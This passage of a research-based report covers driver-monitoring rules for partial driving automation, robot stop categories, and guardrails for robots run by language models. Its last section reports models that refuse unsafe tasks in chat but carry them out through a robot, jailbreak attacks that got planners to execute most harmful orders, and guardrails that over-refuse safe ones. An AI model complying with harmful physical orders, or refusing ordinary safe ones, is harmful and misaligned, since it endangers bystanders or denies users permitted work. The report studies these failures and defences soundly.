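| Phone | Missed in the line of sight | Lap, knees, dashboard, wheel and parts of the windshield view, but not its center | Phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands |
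| Closed eyes | Camera not designed for drowsiness | 1 to 2 seconds counts as a microsleep, 3 or more as sleep | No test |
| Light | Both crashed at night | From near darkness to full daylight | Daylight only |

Driver monitoring is now worth 25 points in Euro NCAP's scheme. Drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two before 2026, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. For many kinds of distraction, Euro NCAP awards at least half the points for making the car's emergency systems react sooner when the driver looks away.

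The European criteria have two weaknesses. They exclude a phone held in the center of the windshield view, close to where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers. They also let the manufacturer decide how long a look at the road counts as a reset. The NTSB describes an earlier version as requiring two seconds. The current version requires a look long enough to take in the situation, and under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories use the minimum the manufacturer declares. A buyer or regulator should ask for that number.

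In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable one, Lexus Teammate, began audible and visual alerts four seconds after the driver looked away. Seven systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert. Manufacturers can change how their systems perform by updating the software, so the ratings of particular cars may be out of date.

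The Mach-E was among the cars rated poor overall, but Ford's systems met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close to meeting those for monitoring. They issued an alert immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and failed only to detect that the driver's hands were full. A car could do this well in the tests and still have the San Antonio flaw, because the test driver looks away continuously, whereas real drivers glance back at the road.

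### How drivers adapt to reminders

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran two month-long studies of drivers in ordinary traffic. In the first, three groups drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Drivers were much more likely to check phones, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when using the system than when driving unassisted. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, from the first weeks to the last, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers could not say whether that explained the differences between the groups.

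In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot monitored them through steering torque. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 16 warnings escalated until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

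Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait and what response the sensor would register. Some used that knowledge to carry on with what they were doing.

The study covered only fourteen drivers in one model of car, so it can't establish how common this is, and it had no comparison group without reminders. But the finding should worry anyone who judges a monitor by its own alarm log, because a maker that saw only escalations would have concluded that drivers became more attentive over the month. To find out whether they did, the maker has to measure something that the reminders don't reward, such as how long drivers look at the road or how soon they notice a hazard.

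Drivers learn a better habit from camera monitoring, because they have to look up to pass its check. If a glance of 0.2 seconds is enough to reset the system, however, they can learn to look up without taking anything in.

### False alarms

When half of a system's hands-off warnings go to people who have a hand on the wheel, those people learn to respond by nudging the wheel rather than by paying attention. Cameras can mistake good driving for inattention, because good drivers often look away from the road ahead. A driver preparing to change lanes who spends one second in three checking the mirrors will look away for 10 seconds in 30.

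Euro NCAP lets carmakers treat glances at mirrors and instruments differently from glances at a phone. It gives no points for warning drivers about mirror and instrument glances, only for making emergency braking or lane keeping more sensitive while the driver looks away. Drivers usually don't notice an unneeded adjustment of this kind, so a carmaker can use it more freely than an alarm. The protocol also allows some systems to stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first. That may be reasonable in manual driving, where the driver has to look up often to steer, but in hands-free driving it would remove the main thing that brings the driver's eyes back to the road.

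Laboratories also log irrelevant warnings during a drive on public roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold points for a feature that drivers would find seriously annoying. This sensibly discourages carmakers from trying to earn points with an oversensitive alarm.

### Dark glasses and different faces

Sunglasses can stop a camera from seeing the driver's eyes if they block enough of the light it uses. That light may be infrared, so lenses that look black to a person can be clear to the camera. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work through lenses that pass more than 70% of that light. If lenses pass less than 15% and the system stops working, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds. The protocol sets no separate requirement for lenses in between. IIHS's eye-tracking tests don't cover sunglasses, because drivers take them off for those tests.

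If the system cannot track the driver's eyes, a notice is enough during manual driving, but a hands-free system then has no other evidence that the driver is paying attention. It should require hands on the wheel or return control to the driver after a warning. Drivers who always wear dark glasses will lose hands-free driving, and makers should tell them so before they buy.

Drivers' faces also differ, so Euro NCAP requires systems to work for people aged 16 to 80, for all six types on a standard scale of skin color, and for eye openings from 6 to 12 millimeters. Software may misclassify naturally narrow eyes as sleepy, or fail to find the pupil. Eyelids are also hard to interpret. In the saved image of the San Antonio driver, one eye seems closed and the other half open, but the driver was apparently looking down at the screen.

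Makers demonstrate most of this in a file they submit, and laboratories check only samples. A system can also have a high overall detection rate but work poorly for some drivers. If it detects 60% of lapses in a tenth of drivers and 99% in everyone else, its overall rate is still 95%. Makers should therefore report detection rates and false alarms separately for each group of drivers.

### Privacy

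Driver monitoring films a person's face for hours, but the car doesn't have to store or send the footage. The Ford Mach-E's monitoring module saves data only after a trigger such as a crash, and keeps about six seconds of gaze data and one image. Ford's telematics programs are more intrusive because they send the company records from ordinary driving. In one program, these records include when the driver looked away and what alerts followed. Drivers must consent to sharing data when they first activate BlueCruise, but owners can opt out later without losing the feature.

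That arrangement is reasonable, and investigators would know far less about both crashes without the saved data. However, drivers who opt out may differ from those who stay, so a maker cannot assume that its fleet data represent everyone. Safety is also a strong reason to keep images inside the car, since people who distrust a camera have a motive to cover it.

### Can monitoring make hands-free driving safe?

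Critics of hands-free partial automation doubt that a better monitor would solve the problem. Decades of research in several industries have shown that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and others, which found that drivers could see a hazard coming and still expect the car to deal with it. A rule based on gaze would not detect these drivers, because their eyes are on the road. In another study the board cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the maker. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said of partial automation in 2024 that there was "little evidence it makes driving safer."

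However, there is evidence that drivers respond to reminders. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, though she added that better safeguards must turn that change into attention. The flaws found so far also have known fixes. In every category IIHS tested, at least one system did well, and counting repeated glances needs no new sensor. The NTSB has not asked Ford to withdraw hands-free driving, and it credits the company with limiting the mode to mapped highways and monitoring drivers with a camera as well as steering torque.

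Supporters can also point out that people look at their phones when they drive manually. A fair test would compare crashes per mile with and without hands-free driving, on the same roads and at similar hours. Ford's crash reports don't allow this comparison because they don't include mileage, and Ford may not have heard of every crash. The company sent NHTSA 35 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal.

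The critics have the stronger case on present evidence. Monitoring can shorten long glances away from the road, which is useful, but nobody has shown that it makes a hands-free driver as ready to brake as one who is steering. Manufacturers should therefore treat monitoring as one layer of protection, and still limit speed and require working emergency braking.

Another option is to give the driver something to do. In 2024 work cited by the NTSB, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with a system that holds the lane a little less precisely. But this works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

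## What the system should do once misuse is detected

When a driver camera detects that nobody is watching the road, the car may still be doing 70 mph. The system has to regain the driver's attention or bring the car to a stop, and either can cause an accident of its own. The usual responses run from mild to severe:

| Response | Trigger | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A first lapse, such as five seconds of looking away | People learn to dismiss frequent warnings |
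| Warn harder, with sound or vibration | No reaction to the first warning | A startled driver may jerk the wheel |
| Slow down | Repeated warnings without a reaction | Traffic behind may run into the car |
| Stop | The driver seems unable to respond | The car becomes an obstacle |
| Call for help | The car is stopping and the driver still does not respond | False calls tie up emergency services |
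| Lock the user out | Repeated lapses, or a single grave one | A drowsy or drunk driver carries on manually |

The system need not start with the mildest response. A sleeping driver won't see a message on a screen, so the car should begin with a loud alarm. A robot arm moving toward a child should stop immediately.

An automatic call should go first to a person who can speak to the people in the car, because the system will sometimes judge a driver unresponsive when a scarf is covering the camera. The car should also switch on its hazard lights and unlock its doors for rescuers.

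### The sequence in UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the drafting of vehicle rules that apply in Europe and many other countries, but not in the United States. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, defines a driver as disengaged when the system determines that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene.

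UNECE concedes that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is paying attention to the road, so the regulation relies on two signs. Drivers are "motorically" disengaged when they take their hands off the wheel, and visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The instrument panel does not count as one of these areas.

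For a driver who looks away and never looks back, the regulation sets the latest time for each response. The distances below are for a car that holds 130 km/h (81 mph, or 36.1 meters per second) until it begins to stop:

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 289 m |
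| 13 seconds | Order to take over the driving at once | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Car begins to stop by itself | 650 m |
| 27 seconds | Car is stationary | 813 m |

The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s², the figure that UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on separate rules for fully automated driving, gives for a fallback stop. Braking from 130 km/h then takes 9 seconds and 163 meters. At a gentler 2 m/s², the total distance grows to 976 meters. The car covers four fifths of the total distance before it starts to brake at the harder rate, and two thirds at the gentler one, so faster warnings would shorten the distance more than harder braking would.

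A driver who lets go of the wheel but keeps looking at the road gets more time to respond. The car may wait 10 seconds before asking for hands on the wheel, another 10 before adding sound or vibration, and 10 more before it begins to stop. A car traveling at 130 km/h would stop about 1,250 meters after the driver let go. Some extra time is reasonable for a driver who can see what is coming, but a driver can also stare at the road while half asleep.

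These are upper limits, and manufacturers may start at any stage or skip stages. Suppose the camera detects that the driver's eyes have been shut for three seconds, which Euro NCAP counts as sleep. If the car goes straight to the order to take over, it must begin stopping within 10 more seconds and will stop after about 630 meters instead of 813.

The sequence does not require the car to slow before the final stop, though it probably should. If the car slows at only 1 m/s² from the eighth second, it will be doing 94 km/h when the stop begins, with about half its original kinetic energy, and will come to rest after 685 meters. The driver may also notice the change of speed sooner than another chime. But slowing increases the difference in speed from the traffic behind, so it has to be gentle and the brake lights or hazard lights have to show it.

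All these times assume that the driver never looks back. The regulation lets a look of as little as 200 milliseconds count as re-engagement if the situation allows, and a look of that length reset the timer in San Antonio. But UNECE also requires makers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back. A car that does not respond to them, like the Ford, should fail that requirement. Makers choose the strategy, though, so two approved cars may respond quite differently to the same driver.

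### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

If the driver still does not respond, the car has to come to "a safe stop." On a highway, a car whose system can make lane changes that it proposes or starts itself must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane when this is possible and safe. A car without such a system may stop where it is.

Stopping in the lane needs little more than the lane keeping and braking the car already has, but it leaves the car as an obstacle, like the Honda in San Antonio. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 of them will come up behind the stopped car in ten minutes. If each driver has only a one-in-10,000 chance of failing to react, the chance of a crash in that time is about 2%.

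A car stopped on the shoulder is out of most drivers' way, though a drowsy driver can still drift into it. Getting there is hard because the car may have to cross another lane, which requires sensors that can detect traffic far behind it. The shoulder may also be missing or already hold a broken-down vehicle with somebody standing beside it.

A car that is going to change lanes should do it before braking, because slowing down first can increase the gap it needs and may leave it stuck in the middle lane. For ordinary lane changes, UNECE requires that the driver approaching from behind be able to avoid the car by braking at no more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the maneuver, while staying at least as far back as the car travels in one second. The 0.4 seconds becomes 1.4 if the car has had the approaching vehicle in view for less than a second. If a truck is approaching in the slow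 lane at 90 km/h, a car that moves over at 80 km/h needs a gap of about 25 meters, but one that has already slowed to 40 km/h needs 49.

How long a vehicle should search for a shoulder depends on whether it needs a driver's supervision. A Level 4 vehicle can drive on to a parking area because it does not need a driver. A Level 2 system does need supervision, so once the driver stops supervising, any further driving is a use that nobody approved. A reasonable compromise is for the Level 2 system to slow down while it searches briefly, within a fixed limit, and to stop in the lane if it finds no shoulder.

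### Locking the user out

A lockout is supposed to penalize misuse. Under Regulation 171, if prolonged inattention has made the car begin stopping by itself more than once, the system must stay off until the next time someone starts the car. This is a weak requirement, because a driver who reads a phone but looks up at each stronger request never triggers the required lockout. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS and MIT study learned roughly that habit and were rarely locked out. A better rule would also count the stronger requests, perhaps locking the driver out after three in an hour.

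Restarting the car also ends the minimum lockout. Tesla's one-week suspensions are harder to wait out, but a longer lockout does more harm when it is imposed by mistake. Requiring two failures before a lockout protects against random errors, but much less against a camera that cannot read a particular driver's eyes, because the same error will recur.

A driver who has just been locked out of the automation for misusing it may be the least fit to drive without it. A lockout should therefore leave emergency braking and lane-departure warnings on, and take effect only after the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. If the driver seems asleep or ill, the car should suggest a place to rest.

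### The 2026 rules on hands-free driving

Under the original Regulation 171, drivers are expected to keep their hands on the wheel. The first set of amendments let systems skip the hands-on requests and start some maneuvers themselves (UNECE, 2024). It became binding on September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

A second set of rules goes further by letting cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. ETSC calls the technology risky, but the committee that votes on UN vehicle regulations adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June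 2026)* (2026).

In January, Norway's representative had welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but said that the new hands-off and self-initiated maneuvers "may make DCAS too close to ADS," according to minutes in UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). DCAS is the UN's term for Level 2 assistance, and ADS means automated driving that needs no supervision. China asked whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to repair deficiencies in the last, which explains the repeated amendments but isn't evidence of safety.

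Norway's worry is well founded. When a car stops asking for hands on the wheel, a driver who looks at the road while thinking of something else no longer triggers the hands-on sequence. The original text requires some check on drivers who give no input for a long time, such as a test for drowsiness, but lets the maker design it. Makers that want a car to drive unsupervised now have another route, since the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

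Countries also disagree about where to allow hands-free driving. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a proposal from April, would let cars under the first set of amendments omit requests to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, which have no intersections or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. In May, France said the concept was meant only for the second set, and Norway asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party sent an amended version to a vote in November 2026.

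### How a robot stops

A robot in a warehouse has no traffic behind it, so stopping at once looks like the safe answer. Whether it is depends on what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately, and brakes or friction stop the robot | The robot may leave its planned path, and anything that power was holding up can fall |
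| 1 | The motors slow the robot under control, and then the power goes off | The controller has to keep working until the robot is still |
| 2 | The motors slow the robot and then hold it still with the power on | A fault could start it moving again |

The category describes how a robot stops, which is separate from who or what triggers the stop. The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for instance when a scanner detects a worker's arm. This is routine, and the robot may resume by itself if its design allows. An emergency stop happens when a person presses a button. It overrides every other command and lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not start the robot moving.

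ISO 10218 requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. A protective stop may also be category 2, which leaves the power on, provided that a safety function monitors the stationary robot and cuts the power if it moves. A category 2 stop is suitable when a worker reaches under the arm for a dropped box. But if the robot starts again as soon as the arm is clear, the worker learns that reaching in has no consequences. After several intrusions in a shift, it would be better for the robot to wait for a supervisor before restarting.

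Cutting the power can injure someone. A gripper that needs electricity or suction to hold on will drop its load, and a 5 kg box that falls 1.5 meters lands with about 74 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules the chest absorbed in the earlier example. Springs that close the gripper, or a vacuum reserve, can hold the load without power. The arm can also drop. If its brakes take a tenth of a second to engage, a freely falling part drops 5 centimeters and reaches about 1 m/s, twice the speed limit calculated for the chest.

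If the arm has trapped someone, locking the brakes will keep it pressed against them. A very small movement can free them. With the chest stiffness used earlier, 25 N per millimeter, a force of 140 N compresses the chest by 5.6 millimeters, so backing the arm off by a centimeter would release the person. The robot should not move much farther, in case someone is behind it. If the power is already off, people nearby need a brake release or joints they can push by hand, and staff need to learn how these work in advance.

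A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is more dangerous for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a bench, because a humanoid balances by constantly moving its motors and falls when it loses power. A category 2 stop keeps it standing but leaves the motors powered beside whoever triggered the stop. The best emergency stop for a humanoid is probably a form of category 1, in which the robot puts both feet down, crouches or kneels, and then cuts the power. This takes longer, so people have to stand farther away.

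A performing robot has no safe way to stop in the middle of a kick, when it is on one foot. If it finishes the movement, it may hit the child in front of it, as happened in Linyi, and if it goes limp, it may fall on the child. The choreographer therefore has to use only movements that the robot can safely abandon at any moment. A drone cannot safely shut down in flight, so its equivalent of a safe stop is a controlled landing.

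### When the human overrides the machine

All these responses assume that the machine may act against its user's wishes. In Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, the driver overrode the machine. A Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The speed limit was 30 mph, so the car had more than five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit.

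The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, found that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that, according to the family, the driver told police he had engaged Autopilot, but the data show the system was FSD.

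The driver told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, while investigators found searches on his phone complaining that FSD was too timid. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that police arrested him for manslaughter and that he had not entered a plea by mid-July. The Next Web also goes too far in writing that the NTSB blamed the driver, because the board has not yet determined a probable cause. The pedal data record the command the car received but can't establish whether the driver meant to give it, because a driver could press the accelerator to the floor after fainting, by mistaking it for the brake or out of impatience.

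Regulation 171 would have given the driver the same power. UNECE requires that drivers be able to override the system at any time. If the driver uses the accelerator to demand more acceleration than the system is providing, the driver's input takes priority over the system's speed control, and the system resumes controlling the speed afterward. If the driver overrides it by braking, it must stay off until the driver acts again. Automation therefore returns more easily after the driver accelerates, which is the more dangerous command, than after the driver brakes.

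The first reason to let the machine refuse a command is to protect people like the woman in the house, who had no say in how anyone drove. A car that steers itself through a neighborhood also needs data on the speed limit and where the street ends, and in Katy the driver's command conflicted with both. If the driver really was unconscious, the car wasn't carrying out anyone's decision when it responded to the pedal.

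However, the car can be wrong. A driver could be caught on a railroad crossing with a train coming, in a car that won't move because it mistakes the lowered barrier for a wall. A pedal that works only sometimes could also confuse a driver in an emergency. The UN rules also hold a Level 2 driver responsible throughout, and it is hard to hold people responsible for a car they cannot command. A maker that let its software overrule the driver would have to accept more of the blame when the software was wrong.

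These objections are strong against a car that can refuse to move but much weaker against one that only limits its speed. A cap slightly above the speed limit would still let the driver break through the barrier and clear the tracks. In Katy, a car held to 35 mph would have had a quarter or less of the kinetic energy it had. The cap's main weakness is that a determined driver could switch FSD off and floor the accelerator. To stop that driver, the cap would also have to apply to manual driving, which many more people would resist.

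Whether the car obeys the driver should depend on whether the driver is trying to slow down or speed up. The car should always obey a conscious driver who brakes, but it should obey a driver who accelerates only up to a limit. If the camera indicates that the driver is unresponsive, the car should ignore an accelerator pedal that is already down until the driver releases it and presses again. If the camera is wrong, this delays an alert driver by about a second. Steering needs similar care because Regulation 171 caps the force needed to override it at 50 N, roughly the weight of five kilograms, and a person slumped over the wheel could easily exert that much during a safe stop.

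For robots, anyone's command to stop should override anyone else's command to move, except when someone has to move a stopped robot to free a person it has pinned. For that case, the robot needs a hold-to-run switch that moves the arm slowly.

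## Making robots that take spoken or written orders refuse harmful ones

A robot can safely obey "stop" without knowing its surroundings, but an order to act may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the room. "Close the microwave" is harmless unless a cat is in the door's way. Robots that use AI to turn ordinary sentences into movement therefore need a guardrail, software that checks their instructions or plans and blocks the harmful ones.

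### From a sentence to a movement

Robots that take spoken or written orders mostly use two kinds of AI model. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, which can be a plan or a call to a ready-made function such as "go to the lobby." A vision-language-action model takes the same inputs but produces motor commands.

Some robots use both. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model observes the room, works out the steps of a task, passes them to an action model and tracks progress until the task is done. A humanoid using this system can be told to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf and carry out the whole task, including the walking.

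The reasoning model is better placed to refuse than the action model because it receives the whole order and can reply in words. The action model may receive only a fragment, such as "pick up the bottle." It also learned by imitating demonstrations, and *HazardArena* (2026) notes that standard demonstration datasets mainly show robots completing tasks, not what they should avoid.

### Refusing in chat and refusing in action

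Developers train and test models' refusals almost entirely in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to a robot by giving seven leading models the same five unsafe tasks through different interfaces. One order was to stab "the thing that's not the bread," which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary. For example, one was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air.

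The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions. In simulation, they refused 25% when asked to write a program for the robot and 19% when asked to direct the gripper themselves using camera images. Six of the models were also given gripper control on a real two-armed robot, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but none of its trials on the real robot.

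The refusal rate in simulation was still only 18% when Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were, so missing information does not explain the drop. In 174 real runs, a model complied with the burner order without once mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these hazards in text. With five tasks and one wording for each, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large for the choice of wording to explain.

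Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested a wider range of hazards in 91 simulated household scenes. In each scene, carrying out the order causes harm, so the only safe response is not to do it. They asked twelve vision-language models whether following the order would be risky, and separately had the same models control a robot arm. They also ran eight action models in the same scenes. The table gives some of the results, as percentages:

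| Model | Judged the order risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88 | 72 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 | 72 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 57 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 7 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| π0.5, an action model | Not asked | 0 | 19 |
| π0.5 after further training | Not asked | 0 | 35 |

In the remaining trials, the robot failed at the task, which is why Qwen3-VL did so little harm. Further training on only hazard-free demonstrations made π0.5 better at ordinary tasks and more harmful in dangerous scenes. Makers should therefore expect action models to become more dangerous as they improve, unless the models also learn when not to act.

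The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so a trial counted as harmful if the robot created a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The vision-language models caused harm in 50% of trials where only the image showed the danger, and in 25% where the original order stated it. In about half of the harmful trials, the model's notes contained no mention of the victim or the hazard.

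One explanation, from *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), is that the usual control program presents every call to the model as a step toward the user's goal and never prompts the model to decide whether to go ahead. The paper proposes adding a separate safety check with its own prompt. The evidence for this check comes from one model on one robot, with 15 hazardous decisions in each condition.

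The high scores in the table's first column don't show whether such a check would let safe orders through, because Chang and colleagues asked about risk only for hazardous orders. A model that called every order risky would have scored 100%. A maker who wants to add the check should first measure how often it flags safe orders as risky.

### RoboGuard, step by step

Researchers have also made robots of this kind, including commercial ones, accept harmful orders. A guardrail therefore has to work even when the planner has accepted such an order. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called RoboGuard, which combines a language model with a form of logic that software can check exactly.

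Take a wheeled robot in an office and the rule "never enter the region in front of the exit while people are present."

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard the rule and a list of the robot's functions, such as goto(place).
2. The robot builds a map of places, the paths between them and the objects near each place. Suppose the map contains a corridor, a lobby, an exit area and a person in the lobby.
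3. A language model reads the rule, the functions and the map, but not the user's order, so nobody can talk it out of the rule. It reasons through the rule in writing and produces a constraint: G(not goto(exit area)). G means "at every step."
4. Meanwhile, the user tells the robot to wait by the exit. The planner, which is another language model, proposes goto(lobby), then goto(exit area).
5. Conventional software turns the constraint into a small machine with two states, "safe" and "violated," and runs the plan through it. The first step leaves the machine in "safe." The second moves it to "violated," and no later step can move it back.
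6. Because the machine has ended in "violated," RoboGuard rejects the plan. If it had ended in "safe," the plan would have gone ahead unchanged.

The logic is called linear temporal logic because it describes what must hold over a sequence of steps. The language model writes the constraint only if the condition "while people are present" is met. The constraint itself does not include that condition, so RoboGuard has to run again whenever the map changes.

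Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as following the user's plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the constraints. The planner would have to produce a repaired plan, such as waiting in the lobby, on its next attempt.

They also prove that this stage always enforces the constraints it receives, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover whether the language model wrote the right constraints, and the exit example shows how easily a reasonable one can fall short. In the test system, goto finds its own route. If the quickest way to a storeroom runs past the exit, the plan goto(storeroom) would apparently still pass, because it does not include the exit area. The constraint also forbids only going to the exit area, so it does not require a robot already there to leave when somebody arrives.

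A designer could instead allow the robot to enter the exit area as long as it moves on. In temporal logic, this becomes "if the robot goes to the exit area, then at some later step it goes elsewhere." But "later" has no time limit, so a robot that blocks the exit for an hour and then leaves has still obeyed the rule. The designer needs to add a clock or use a logic that includes one.

### How RoboGuard performed

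Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful orders, such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a hazardous area or driving into a person. They tried each version in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. The planner used the language model GPT-4o.

Without RoboGuard, the planner carried out 1.3% of harmful orders when they were plainly worded and 92.3% under the most effective attack prepared in advance. RoboGuard reduced the latter figure to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings, the planner carried out 5.2%. In one set of tests, removing the written reasoning in step 3 raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%.

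RoboGuard also stopped all 35 attacks on a real robot, but with so few trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 8%.

These are good results against people who want to do harm, but most of the orders stated their harmful purpose in words. An order that sounds harmless can still be dangerous because of what is in the room. RoboGuard's map contains places and objects but not the arc through which a microwave door swings, so RoboGuard has no obvious way to represent the danger to the cat.

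### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

RoboGuard used only three rules in its main tests: respect privacy, do not harm people and avoid hazardous areas. A robot constitution is a similar but often longer set of written rules that steers a model's behavior. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions automatically from real-world data and had software amend them to add nuance. They tested these constitutions on ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, drawn partly from hospital injury reports.

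With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time. Makers, customers and regulators can read a constitution and argue about it, which they can't do with a model's internal numbers. But the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six, which makes it a poor final safeguard.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV with 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. Three leading models at the time identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best model correctly judged how a proposed action would change the risk only 74% of the time, and two of the three were much worse at recognizing risks in video than in text.

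The images tested whether a model could respect a limit written into its instructions, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm. The models broke such limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Training one model on just 200 examples gave it the lowest violation rate, so the weakness is partly due to a lack of training. Until makers fix it, stating a robot's load limit in words is a weak control against overloading.

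A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to an action model, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

Orders to robots can cause harms other than physical injury, including discrimination. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested language models on decisions such as how close a robot should come to different people, what facial expression it should show them and whom it should rescue. Models gave discriminatory answers and accepted violent and unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A robot can rescue some groups last without exceeding any limit on speed or force, so a guardrail that checks only for injuries would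 miss this discrimination.

### Refusing too much

A guardrail that blocks every order is safe but makes the robot useless. If a household gives its robot 50 orders a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of them, the family will face one needless refusal a day and will soon look for a way to turn the guardrail off.

RoboGuard let through every safe task in its tests, but there were only ten, such as inspecting a plant and counting chairs. A guardrail that wrongly blocked a fifth of safe orders would still pass ten such tests about one time in nine. The tasks were also all clearly harmless. A better test would pair each harmful order with a nearly identical safe one, such as closing the microwave when the cat is inside and closing it when the cat is asleep on the sofa. Chang and colleagues included 12 safe scenes of this kind.

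Asking a person is often better than refusing, because the person may be able to remove the danger, for example by moving a cat out of the way. But as *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns, a robot that asks too readily can overwhelm its operators and slow down the work. If one operator oversees 100 robots that each receive 50 orders a day, and 5% of the orders lead to a question, the operator will get 250 questions a day and will probably start approving orders without checking them.

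### Harm spread over innocent steps

Orders that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, one person might tell a robot to leave a pan on the stove, and an hour later, when the pan has a plastic lid on it, another might tell the robot to turn on the burner. The danger can also depend on the sequence of steps. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. Wiping the sink becomes safe once the robot has moved the blender to the countertop.

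A check on the whole plan, like RoboGuard's, can enforce a rule about the order of steps, such as "move the blender first." But it can't relate an order to one given an hour earlier unless the map records the effects of the earlier order. The guardrail should therefore check the state each action will leave the room in, as well as the words of the latest order.

A robot also has to keep checking for harm throughout a task. In the real-robot trials, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those 12 the warning sign had been legible in the first camera image. Chang and colleagues similarly found that 88% of safe refusals came before the arm moved. Models seem to check for safety only at the start, if at all. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes 540 tasks that test safety over a longer sequence and 1,092 that test a single moment, which should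 make this weakness easier to measure.

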